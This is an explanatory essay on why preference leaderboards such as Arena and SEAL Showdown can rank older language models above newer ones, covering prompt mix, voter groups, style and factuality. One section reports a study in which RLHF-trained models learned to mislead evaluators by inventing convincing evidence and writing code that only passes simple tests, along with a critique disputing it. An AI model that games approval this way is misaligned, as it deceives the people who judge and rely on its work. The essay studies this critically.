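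Meta's Llama 3 70B came close to this in spring 2024, when it was about level with the five strongest models on Arena, winning 48% to 51% of its non-tied battles against each. But LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that it won around 60% on open-ended creative requests, such as writing the first chapter of a novel. When LMSYS scored 1,000 battles by prompt difficulty, Llama 3's win rate fell from above half on the easiest prompts to the low 40s on the hardest. If more of the prompts had been mathematics and fewer had been fiction, it would have ranked clearly lower.

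### When both answers are good enough

A more capable model can lose on easy prompts because its skill at harder tasks rarely affects the vote. One of the simple prompts that LMSYS took from Arena is "what is cake". Any current model can answer that, so a voter who has to choose can only compare length, layout and tone.

A leaderboard can fail to show a large improvement when the older model already answers most requests adequately. Suppose an older model answers 90 of 100 requests adequately and a newer one answers all 100. The newer model wins the 10 that the older one gets wrong. On the other 90, voters prefer the older model's manner 56% of the time, so the newer model wins about 40. That gives it just under 50 wins in all, and it ranks slightly below the older model.

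A 56% preference isn't extreme, since in LMSYS's 2024 figures an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival was preferred just as often. As models get better, a smaller preference for Old's manner can cancel New's improvement. If Old fails on only 4 requests in 100, a preference of just over 52% is enough.

### What Arena's users ask

The best public description of Arena's prompts comes from the 140,000 conversations it released in July 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives these shares for new prompts:

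| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% |
| Coding | 25.8% |
| Instruction following | 21.0% |
| More than one turn | 17.8% |
| Long query | 13.5% |
| Creative writing | 11.7% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. People wrote in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half of the prompts were in English.

Most conversations are short. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, although one session reached 118 votes. After each vote, users can continue with a new pair of models, which receive the winning answer as context. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later votes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails its predecessor by only about a point, so a slightly larger share of long conversations might have put it ahead.

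In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. Greetings made up 2.1% of the data. Many other repeats came from people trying one prompt on several pairs of models, or from common test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in popular benchmarks.

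Test questions become more common when a developer releases a model. In the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, many of the most frequent prompts were versions of "How many r's are in strawberry?" A new model can therefore receive some of its first votes on an unusual set of prompts, although those early votes matter less as more come in.

The share of prompts classified as hard rose from about 20% in May 2024, according to LMSYS, to 37% a year later. In the invented example, the older model would lead by 7 points at the earlier share and trail by 17 at the later one. Part of the increase comes from replacing the classifier, the language model that sorts the prompts. Measured against the judgments of four larger models, the original classifier found 49% of hard prompts, and its replacement found 60%. If false alarms are also taken into account, the new classifier would have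 labeled about 24% of the 2024 prompts as hard, so most of the growth appears to be real.

### Hard and Expert prompts

LMSYS had a language model check every prompt against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt enters the Hard category if it meets at least six. "Hello" meets none. A request for a lettuce fertilizer recipe with exact amounts of each nutrient meets six, as does a request to solve a standard integral step by step.

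Some models' rankings shifted noticeably when LMSYS introduced the category for hard prompts. Meta's small Llama 3 8B was about level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general, but fell well behind on hard ones. Claude 2.1 and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did notably better on hard prompts than overall. Both are among the newer models that seemed to do worse than their predecessors, so a shortage of hard prompts may have contributed to their low overall scores. Confirming this would require showing that their predecessors gained less on hard prompts.

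In November 2025, Arena added a much stricter category called Expert, which contains 5.5% of prompts. Arena selects these prompts for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. It also began sorting prompts into eight occupational fields, including medicine, law and the software category in which the recent Claude Opus models are almost level.

Expert prompts can separate models that look equal overall. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on December 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning scored 1460 in the general ranking, 5 points behind xAI's Grok 4.1. On expert prompts, it scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440, which means Opus 4.5 should win 65% of their matchups on these prompts.

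Applying the mixture calculation to these real models, if Opus 4.5 wins 65% of battles on expert prompts and 49.3% overall, it must win about 48.4% of the rest. The two models would be level overall if expert prompts made up 10% of battles instead of 5.5%. Opus 4.5 had joined the ranking only five days earlier, so its expert score must be imprecise, but a 105-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

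LMArena also calculated how much each model's score changes when only expert prompts count. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9. GPT-4o lost between 29 and 39 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5 series and its o3 and o4 reasoning models gained between 14 and 35. An older model like GPT-4o therefore scores considerably better in the general ranking than it does on expert prompts.

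Harder prompts don't always favor the newer model, though. Grok 4 gained 22 points on expert prompts and Grok 4.1 lost 25, so the older model gained 47 points relative to its successor. If a developer tunes a new version for everyday conversation, the general ranking can place it higher than its results on expert prompts would.

### A ranking for each prompt

Small categories of prompts get few votes. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and Arena would have to collect close to a million votes overall to get them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, in its description of 128,287 released votes, notes that Arena prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so pooling votes on identical prompts doesn't help either.

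Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate a ranking for each prompt by learning from similar ones. They replaced the part of a small language model that produces text with one that produces a rating for each of 130 models. They then trained the modified model to predict the results of up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The simplest version keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives each model a separate rating for every prompt.

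To rank models for a particular mix of prompts, the method predicts the win rates on each prompt, averages them, and fits one set of ordinary ratings to the averages. This usually takes only 100 to 250 prompts. A company could use its customers' questions to check whether a newer model would be worse for them, without collecting any votes itself.

The prompt strongly affected which model people preferred. Frick and colleagues tested how well different rankings predicted 41,507 votes kept out of the training. Prompt-specific rankings improved on the general ranking by several times as much as the general ranking improved on a blind guess. They also estimated that OpenAI's newer o1-mini was much better than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

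Frick and colleagues also tested the method on Arena, with a router that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicts will win. The best version of the router scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model available to it. That 25-point lead, enough to win 54% of battles, came entirely from matching existing models to prompts. Luck may have contributed, because the best version was not the largest and they could not explain why it did so well. But all four versions scored higher than any single model available to them.

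The per-prompt ratings still come from votes, so they include any preference for a model's style. They can show that people prefer o1-mini for arithmetic, but not whether that is because its answers are correct.

### Votes from ordinary chats

Arena's visitors usually know they are about to compare two models. Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, interrupts people who are already using a chatbot for something else. A user can decline the comparison before seeing any answers. If she accepts, her current model and a rival reply to her message with their names hidden. She picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the chat continues from the winning answer.

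The users are Scale AI's own contributors, who get free access to the models for work and private use. Scale verifies them and allows one account each. Their median age is 31, and nearly nine in ten have been to college. People with fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking.

Most of their requests are everyday ones, such as factual questions, small talk and writing tasks. Coding makes up 12.4% of requests, about half its share on Arena, and reasoning makes up 4.0%. A language model classified most prompts as needing no more than a high school or undergraduate education to answer.

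The mix also depends on what users do for a living. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) classified 583,043 opening prompts from the same application. Software engineers used 71% of their prompts to solve problems, while legal professionals used 32% of theirs for drafting and other work on language. When medical professionals asked about their own field, 61% of their prompts were highly difficult. A leaderboard with more doctors among its users would probably get harder medical questions.

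Showdown provides some direct evidence of the ceiling. Scale compared Claude models with and without extended reasoning, so that each pair differed only in how long the model worked on its answer. The reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts but had little or no advantage on the rest. Their overall rank did not rise because difficult prompts were too rare.

### GPT-5's low rank

The most surprising result on Showdown concerns GPT-5, which was near the top of many capability tests. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* distinguishes the reasoning model, called simply GPT-5, from GPT-5 Chat, the version without reasoning that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. The ranking covered 22 models, and models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. The OpenAI models placed as follows:

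| Model | Rank with style control | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 11 |
| o3 (Medium) | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-5 (Low) | 14 | 18 |
| o4-mini (Medium) | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (Medium) | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 21 | 20 |

In user rankings that control for style, GPT-5 placed lower the more it reasoned. It also placed below o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released about four months earlier, when both were set to Medium reasoning.

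Scale first checked whether a shortage of coding prompts had hurt GPT-5's ranking, since OpenAI had optimized the model for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In a ranking of 18 models, GPT-5 at Low placed eighth on coding prompts and tenth on the others. At Medium it placed 16th and 14th, and at High 18th and 17th. Coding has fewer votes, so more models share the upper ranks, and GPT-5 should have placed slightly higher there even if its relative strength was the same. These results give little sign that more coding prompts would have improved its ranking. But coding questions in a chat are quite different from the long programming tasks OpenAI had in mind.

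Scale also wondered whether people in the middle of a chat were voting carelessly. It asked human annotators to write prompts designed to reveal differences between GPT-5 and 12 other models, then to choose the better answer. GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with 11 of the 12. It won 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 31% against GPT-4.1 and 45% against o3. It beat only o4-mini, winning 53%. Scale reports a total of 846 comparisons, although the individual results add up to 918.

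Each percentage comes from about 80 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 10 points. GPT-5's result against o3 could therefore be a tie, but its losses to GPT-4.1 and most of the others are too large to be chance. Careless voting in everyday chats is not a good explanation for GPT-5's low rank.

### Formatting, waiting and effort

Formatting might explain more. Scale used the models' raw output, so GPT-5 may have lost votes because its text was plain, as o3 and o4-mini seem to have. GPT-5 Chat, which OpenAI tuned for conversation, did far better, so presentation more broadly probably matters. But GPT-5 at Medium still ranked 19th after Scale adjusted for length, Markdown and loading time. Any remaining problem would have to be something these measures miss, such as dense or overly technical writing. The annotators' results weren't adjusted this way, so formatting could explain some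 of those losses.

Impatience with the wait for models that reason longer is a less likely cause, because Showdown's users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load.

The finding about effort depends partly on style control, which takes points away from slow models because slower answers won more votes. With style control, GPT-5 ranked highest at Low effort, followed by Medium and then High. Without it, Low and Medium tied for 18th place and High was 20th. Scale also tested five Claude models with and without extended reasoning. All five ranked higher without extended reasoning when Scale applied style control, but only three did when Scale removed it.

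Like the adjustment for length, this one may remove some real quality if answers improve when the model reasons for longer. The unadjusted ranks support only the weaker conclusion that extra effort did not win GPT-5 any votes.

Most prompts were easy enough for GPT-5 at Low reasoning effort, which could explain why more effort brought no gain, but not why scores would fall. For scores to fall, GPT-5's answers would have to become less appealing as it reasoned more, and Scale did not find out how that would happen.

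Later OpenAI models ranked much higher than GPT-5 on Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard. A table saved in March 2026 lists GPT-5 24th of 26 models, GPT-5.1 ninth and GPT-5.2 11th, all at the Medium setting. Reasoning models therefore don't inevitably rank low with ordinary users. GPT-5.1 is only two places above the newer GPT-5.2, but it also ranks above it on Arena, which has a different group of voters.

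On Arena, then, a Max setting isn't necessarily an advantage. The extra effort may not have helped Claude Opus 5, but it also trailed Opus 4.6 at High, so effort alone can't explain Opus 5's lower rank.

### Opus 4.6 on hard prompts

A shortage of hard prompts on Arena is probably not the only reason Claude Opus 4.6 ranked above its successors. If it were, the newer models should lead on hard prompts, but in the June 2026 figures for hard English prompts, Opus 4.8 was 23 points behind, about the same as its deficit in the later overall ranking. If those early figures are roughly right, changing the share of hard prompts would barely affect the gap and would not reverse the order. Opus 4.8 also did not take the lead when votes from direct chats brought in harder requests.

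The ceiling could still matter within the Hard category, because LMSYS's criteria describe the request, not how often models fail at it. The fertilizer recipe and the standard integral both count as hard, but two leading models from 2026 would probably answer them well. Expert prompts, or prompts on which at least one of the two models makes a mistake, would be a better test.

Even so, the ceiling only limits how much Opus 4.8 can gain from being more capable, and doesn't explain why voters prefer the older model when both answers are good. Suppose Opus 4.8 wins every battle on the 10% of hard prompts where Opus 4.6 fails, and Opus 4.6 never wins on capability. For Opus 4.8 to trail by 23 points, voters would have to choose Opus 4.6 on 59% of the remaining prompts, which is a lead of about 65 points on those prompts from the manner of its answers alone.

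## Who votes and what they can judge

A ranking built from votes depends on the voters as well as the models. If voters don't notice a mistake, they won't favor a model for avoiding it. An older model can then stay ahead of a more accurate successor because people like its style. The order can also change with who votes, since one group may like a style that another finds tiresome.

### The crowd on Arena

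Arena's voters are volunteers who get free access to leading models. The founders had also approached experts, but cofounder Ion Stoica said almost all of them declined for lack of time, according to a ZDNet Korea article produced partly with AI tools.

Chiang and colleagues expected the volunteers to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the newest models. Around the start of 2024, the site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when it added models or updated the ranking. A new model may therefore get many of its first votes from people who follow AI news closely.

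Arena's public data contain little else about these people. The log that Chen and colleagues studied, with about 1.8 million battles from 2023 and 2024, identifies voters only by a scrambled network address. It includes the language of each prompt but not the voter's age, occupation or education. Even the address doesn't reliably identify one person, because people in an office may share an address and one person may vote from several.

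The log contains 491,867 addresses, averaging fewer than four votes each, but the busiest 1% account for 22% of the votes on pairs of unchanged models. Arena's filters remove people who seem to vote arbitrarily, but a sincere voter who knows nothing about the subject would probably pass them.

People who use a model at work may be more likely to notice its mistakes than Arena voters. An accountant who asks about a tax rule probably knows something about tax already, and a client may eventually complain if the answer is wrong. An Arena voter may ask the same question out of curiosity and never find out that she chose the wrong answer. Some accountants surely vote on Arena too, but the public log can't show how many.

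### Agreement with experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of Arena's votes by asking Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, to rejudge a random sample of 160 battles. Each battle was between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine.

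| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Its win rate among voters | Its win rate among experts | Voters agreeing with each expert | Experts agreeing with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. However, much of the agreement between voters and experts comes from the choice of models. Both groups preferred GPT-4 Turbo in most battles, so they would have agreed about 71% of the time, ignoring ties, even if their choices in individual battles had been unrelated. They actually agreed 77% of the time on average. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, compared with 77% expected by chance.

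The check therefore shows that Arena's voters can recognize a much stronger model over many battles. It is weaker evidence that they can tell which of two successive versions of a model is better, because those versions are usually much closer in strength.

Voters also gave GPT-4 Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did. On Arena's scale, the voters' win rates correspond to leads of about 250 points over Llama 2 and 200 over GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with about 350 and 315 for the experts' average win rates. Voters disagreed with experts more than experts disagreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Random mistakes shrink a better model's lead but don't reverse it, so a weaker model can come out ahead only if voters' mistakes favor it.

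### Confident mistakes

Confident wording can lead raters to make mistakes that favor one model. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use simple or complex language, and included a baseline without one. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

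The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused the request.

| Tone requested | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the authoritative answers as the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors even though they were instructed to check facts using Wikipedia or Google.

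The researchers' order is less certain than it looks. They checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The uncertain answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for authoritative answers is too large for either problem to explain, though it could be explained if the researchers were much too strict.

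Hosking and colleagues also had separate groups of crowdworkers rate the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.68). In an earlier part of the study, refusals lowered quality ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. So a newer model that admits uncertainty more often could seem less accurate to voters even if it makes fewer mistakes.

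Voters who overlook errors can miss most of an improvement in accuracy. Suppose Old makes a mistake on 10% of requests that New answers correctly, and people otherwise like the two models' answers equally well. If voters always noticed the mistakes, New would win 55% of battles and lead by 35 Arena points. If they noticed only one mistake in five, roughly the crowdworkers' rate for ordinary answers, New would win 51% and lead by 7 points. Old would then rank above New if voters preferred its style just over 51% of the time in the battles where they noticed no mistake.

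### Training a model to win approval

Training a model on human preferences could also make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that a reward model predicts people will like. In one experiment, they built the reward model from Arena votes.

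They used it to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on questions about long passages. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right, and paid them $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

After the training, these evaluators accepted the model's answer 9.4 percentage points more often, but the model was hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model was better at inventing convincing evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent.

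Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. They rewarded another model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators tended to check programs with simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points with little gain in correctness, and the students accepted 47.9% of faulty programs, up from 29.6%.

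These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and gave the model easy ways to raise its reward without doing the task. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training for approval gives a model some incentive to mislead people.

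It is therefore unclear whether ordinary training on Arena votes makes a model's errors more convincing. But even before the training, evaluators who had the passage in front of them and a bonus for being right accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and this result depends much less on the disputed code.

Both experiments used models that are now very old. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for voters to notice. The old error rates don't directly apply to a comparison between two Claude Opus models from 2026.

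### When groups of voters disagree

People may prefer different answers even when neither contains a mistake. Suppose Old explains everything at length and New is brief, and students prefer New in 40% of battles while engineers prefer it in 60%. New would then be 70 points behind Old among students and 70 points ahead among engineers.

If each group casts half the votes, the two models tie, although neither group considers them equal. Old leads by 14 points if students cast 60% of the votes, and New leads by 14 if engineers do. The order can therefore reverse even if the models and each group's preferences stay the same.

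A small number of very active voters could have a similar effect, because Arena counts votes rather than people. Suppose the busiest 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, as in Chen and colleagues' data, and choose New 30% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 55% of the time. New would lead by 33 rating points if each person counted equally, but Old would lead by about 3 if each vote counted equally. It is unknown whether Arena's busiest voters have unusual tastes, but Chen and colleagues found that leaving them out barely changed how fast voters grew harsher.

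Arena voters' standards seem to have risen at different rates in different languages. For unchanged pairs of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose in each of the seven most common languages, by 1.52 to 3.75 percentage points a month. The language groups may still have preferred the same models.

The French government's compar:IA has a design much like Arena's but has attracted different voters. It collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026 from volunteers who didn't need an account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). About 89% of the prompts were in French, and nearly a third concerned science, technology or education.

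Schools and universities use compar:IA widely. Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through PIX, a national platform for digital skills. That could greatly increase students' share of the votes, as in the invented example.

The compar:IA site has published a Bradley-Terry ranking since November 2025. Termignon and colleagues call the positions indicative because they depend on the prompts, the users and who chooses to take part. If an older model led its successor on Arena but trailed it on compar:IA, the voters' tastes could be the reason, but so could differences in language, subject or scoring. The scores on compar:IA include reactions to individual messages as well as votes on whole conversations.

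Because compar:IA doesn't ask users about themselves, its data can't show whether students and office workers prefer different models. A leaderboard that records demographics, as Prolific's HUMAINE does, can rank the models separately for each group. It can also weight the groups by their share of the population instead of by how often they vote.

### Votes that require reasons

The voting procedure can change what people pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues had some crowdworkers check answers for a list of errors before rating their overall quality, while others only gave the rating. For almost every type of error, the first group's ratings were more closely related to the errors. Arena voters don't have to check anything before choosing a winner.

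*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much more demanding procedure to compare how well 15 models handle social situations. In one scene, a successful founder has coffee with a former colleague who is facing a reorganization at work. A model plays one of them, writing the character's thoughts and then what the character says or does next.

Trained, paid annotators compare the answers from two unnamed models. They judge up to seven kinds of inference about the characters, such as what they feel, want or know, then the character's thinking as a whole and how appropriate the behavior is. They must explain their judgments in writing. At least three people judge each comparison, and the majority decides.

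Taking a majority vote widens the gaps between models. If each annotator independently preferred one model 53% of the time, a majority of three would choose it 54.5% of the time, and a 20-point lead would become about 31 points. Scores from Social Arena and Arena are therefore not comparable, even though both come from pairs of answers.

More careful voting doesn't guarantee that newer models rank higher. Qwen3-Max was among the top three, while Qwen3.5-397B, from Alibaba's next generation of models, scored much lower despite similar results in science and coding. The two belong to different product lines, so this isn't strictly a comparison between older and newer versions of the same model. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, but the annotators didn't know which models they were judging.

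Social Arena can't show how much the written reasons mattered, because its task differs too much from Arena's. Its answers are single turns of role-play, which leave little room for the headings and long explanations that can win votes elsewhere. A direct test would collect quick votes and votes with written reasons on the same ordinary answers. Scale AI's follow-up on GPT-5 came closer, but its annotators also wrote new prompts.

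Careful voting is also expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes, about $7.50 per vote. At that price, the 9.2 million votes in Arena's text ranking would have cost about $69 million. Each model in Social Arena took part in only about 760 battles. By the square-root rule for Arena's scores, 760 battles would give an interval of about ±23 points, too wide to confirm most of the inversions on Arena.

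### Testing for a change of voters

A change in voters can put an older model above a newer one only if many of the older model's votes came from a different group than the newer model's. The mix of voters can change quickly. On August 7, 2024, Arena's daily battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. OpenAI updated GPT-4o that same week, so the August version, which ranks below the May version, may have received its first votes from an unusual group.

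The simplest test is to recalculate both scores using only votes cast after the newer model joined. For Claude Opus, this means discarding the votes Opus 4.6 received between February and June 2026, before Opus 4.8 joined. If Opus 4.6's lead remained about the same, a change of voters during those months could not be the main cause of it. LMSYS's retest of GPT-4 in 2023 used the same idea.

In another test, Chen and colleagues looked for voters who had judged the same pair of unchanged models more than a month apart. They found only 11,642 such votes across 459 pairs, or about 25 per pair. With 25 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about 20 percentage points, so this method can't explain an inversion in which the older model wins 53% of battles.

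Combining votes from many pairs of models gives enough data but can hide a change in taste. Suppose voters come to prefer brief answers, and the stronger model is the briefer one in half of the pairs. The stronger model would then win more often in those pairs and less often in the others, so the average win rate of stronger models could stay the same. Chen and colleagues found a flat average for 2024, which is compatible with such a change. A better test would be to track how often the briefer model wins in the same pairs of models over time, and then do the same for the warmer or more confident model.

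Researchers could test whether different voters would reverse the order by showing saved pairs of answers from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to Arena volunteers and to people who use such models at work. They could ask half of each group to check the answers for errors before voting. If only the people who checked preferred Opus 4.8, overlooked errors would be a likely reason for its lower rank. If the people who use models at work preferred it even without checking, its lower rank would more likely come from who votes on Arena.

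## How well preference scores predict capability and helpfulness

An Arena vote directly records only whether a user liked an answer, but people often treat the resulting score as a measure of correctness, ability and usefulness too. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that splits household bills according to income. She may like the look of the answer even if the formula is wrong. Her vote also doesn't show whether the model can write a whole accounting program or only simple formulas, or whether the people in her household end up paying the right amounts.

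### Predicting votes

Arena's scores summarize which answers people choose. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which immediately rates a new model on real tasks to predict the score it would get from votes. The reported correlation between these ratings and the scores from votes is above 0.98, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together.

This figure is impressive, but it measures how well votes can be predicted. If voters favor long, warm answers, an accurate forecast has to favor them too. It can therefore predict votes well without showing which model is most capable or helpful. A forecast that relies on a language model as judge may also reflect that model's biases. Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

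A correlation of 0.98 also allows frequent errors in ranking models with similar scores. Suppose model scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. The typical forecast error is then 100 × √(1 − 0.98²), or about 20 points. If the errors are independent, the forecast will put two models in the wrong order about 36% of the time when they are 10 points apart, about 19% of the time when they are 25 points apart, and almost never when they are 100 points apart.

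### Why neighbors are the hard case

The same problem affects any comparison between Arena scores and tests of capability. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Arena score | Score on a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 10% |
| B | 1150 | 30% |
| C | 1300 | 50% |
| D | 1480 | 84% |
| E | 1490 | 82% |
| F | 1500 | 80% |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.996. Among D, E and F it is −1, because the model that voters like most does worst on the test. This reversal barely affects the overall correlation, since the differences among the top three are tiny compared with the distance between them and model A. Statisticians call this restriction of range, where a relationship that is strong across a wide range of values can weaken, vanish or reverse within a narrow part of it.

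Arena's text ranking of November 22, 2026, matches capability when models are far apart. Its last thirteen places belong to small models from 2023, such as LLaMA 13B and Dolly 2.0, and its first fifteen belong to models from 2026, which are clearly more capable. The order of models closer together is much harder to explain by capability. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o is 101st, ahead of three later OpenAI models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.2 (High) in 108th place, GPT-5 (High) in 113th and o3 in 119th.

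A new model nearly always ranks close to the one it replaces. A high correlation across hundreds of models is therefore good evidence that Arena rankings separate 2026 models from 2023 models, but it does little to show that they order Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 correctly by ability.

### Are preferred answers more accurate?

Voters often miss factual errors, so a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy. In July 2026, Arena measured the connection between preference and accuracy in a random sample of its own battles. It extracted every claim that someone could check on the web, leaving out opinions and fiction. AI systems with web search then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won the battle on factuality, and a larger difference meant a larger margin.

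The text sample covered about 130,000 battles and more than 1.3 million claims, of which 87% were true. Answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would contain no false ones. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would leave more answers free of them, but voters still have many mistakes to notice.

Models with higher preference scores were slightly more factual, but the relationship was weak, and Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal". One plausible reason is that refusing to answer avoids false claims, but voters dislike it. Another is that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote, but it gives the model more chances to be wrong.

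Before Claude Opus 4.8, the most factual version of Opus was 4.5, from November 2025. Opus 4.6 is less factual than both, yet it outranks both in votes. This is the clearest sign that its lead over Opus 4.8 doesn't come from more accurate answers, though the order alone doesn't show how large the difference in accuracy is.

Voters can also prefer a newer model that is less accurate than its predecessor, so a ranking can mislead even when it places the newer model higher, as people expect. Arena describes xAI's Grok 4 as solidly factual and the Grok 4.1 series as much worse, but in the November ranking Grok 4.1 is 69th and Grok 4 is 160th. In July, Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, although voters preferred the later Gemini 3 Pro.

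Arena now offers a version of the text ranking that combines votes with factuality. It fits one set of ratings to both by minimizing

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality

Loss measures how badly the ratings fit the results, and w, the weight on factuality, is 25% by default. For small gaps, a model's combined lead is roughly the weighted average of its leads on votes and factuality. At the default weight, Opus 4.8 would need a factuality rating about 60 points higher than Opus 4.6's to cancel a 20-point deficit in votes, because 25% of 60 equals 75% of 20.

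Factuality in this sense is narrower than correctness. A wrong dose and a wrong birth year each count as one false claim. An answer can be entirely true and still fail to answer the question, which is one reason Arena keeps votes in the mixture. The AI systems that check the claims can also make mistakes, although Arena adjusts their probabilities using claims with verified labels.

### Capability indices in autumn 2026

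The Epoch Capabilities Index fits a single scale to results from many benchmarks, so it depends less on the quirks of any one of them. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 and Opus 4.7 at 156.3, both at Max effort. Their intervals overlap, running from about 152 to 163 and from about 153 to 164, so the index can't establish which model is more capable. Arena can't separate them either, with 1503 points for Opus 4.6 and 1501 for Opus 4.7 at High effort.

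Epoch's index and Arena agree on the order of models that are further apart. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index, 5.6 less than Opus 4.6, and ranks more than a hundred places lower on Arena. Even so, the two models' intervals on Epoch's index overlap.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined Arena's text ranking on September 11 but was not among the top fifteen on November 22, so it had at most 1493 points. That put it at least 10 points behind Opus 4.6, a model released seven months earlier. No other OpenAI model made the top fifteen. The table compares Astra with four other models on two indices from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks. The figures in the middle column come from the company's launch-day comparison, which Willison quoted on September 3.

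| Model | Arena text ranking, November 22 | Intelligence Index, September 3 | Coding Agent Index, September 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9th (1502) | 66 | 62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 12th (1498) | above 61 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | below 15th | 61 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | below 15th | 61 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | below 15th | – | 60 |

On launch day, the Intelligence Index had the same top three models as Arena, in the same order. Astra's modest Arena rank therefore doesn't prove that voters missed its ability. On the Coding Agent Index, however, which tests long programming tasks, Astra shares first place, and Opus 5 is only 2 points behind.

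Capability indices also depend on choices, such as which tests to include. On launch day, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 2 points on the Coding Agent Index. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the lead at 7 points. Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a test of command-line work, against 37% for Sol. It also led on a test of questions about code, 62% to 54%, but trailed on a software engineering test, 68% to 72%. The index is close to the simple average of the three scores. Without Terminal-Bench, Astra's average lead would fall from 7 points to about 2.

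Artificial Analysis also ran each model in a different program for managing its work, Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Part of any difference between the models' results may come from the programs.

### What programmers prefer and what helps them

A capable model can still fail to help its user, for example by solving a harder problem than the one the user has. To measure helpfulness, researchers have to record both which answers people prefer and what those people then get done, and few studies record both.

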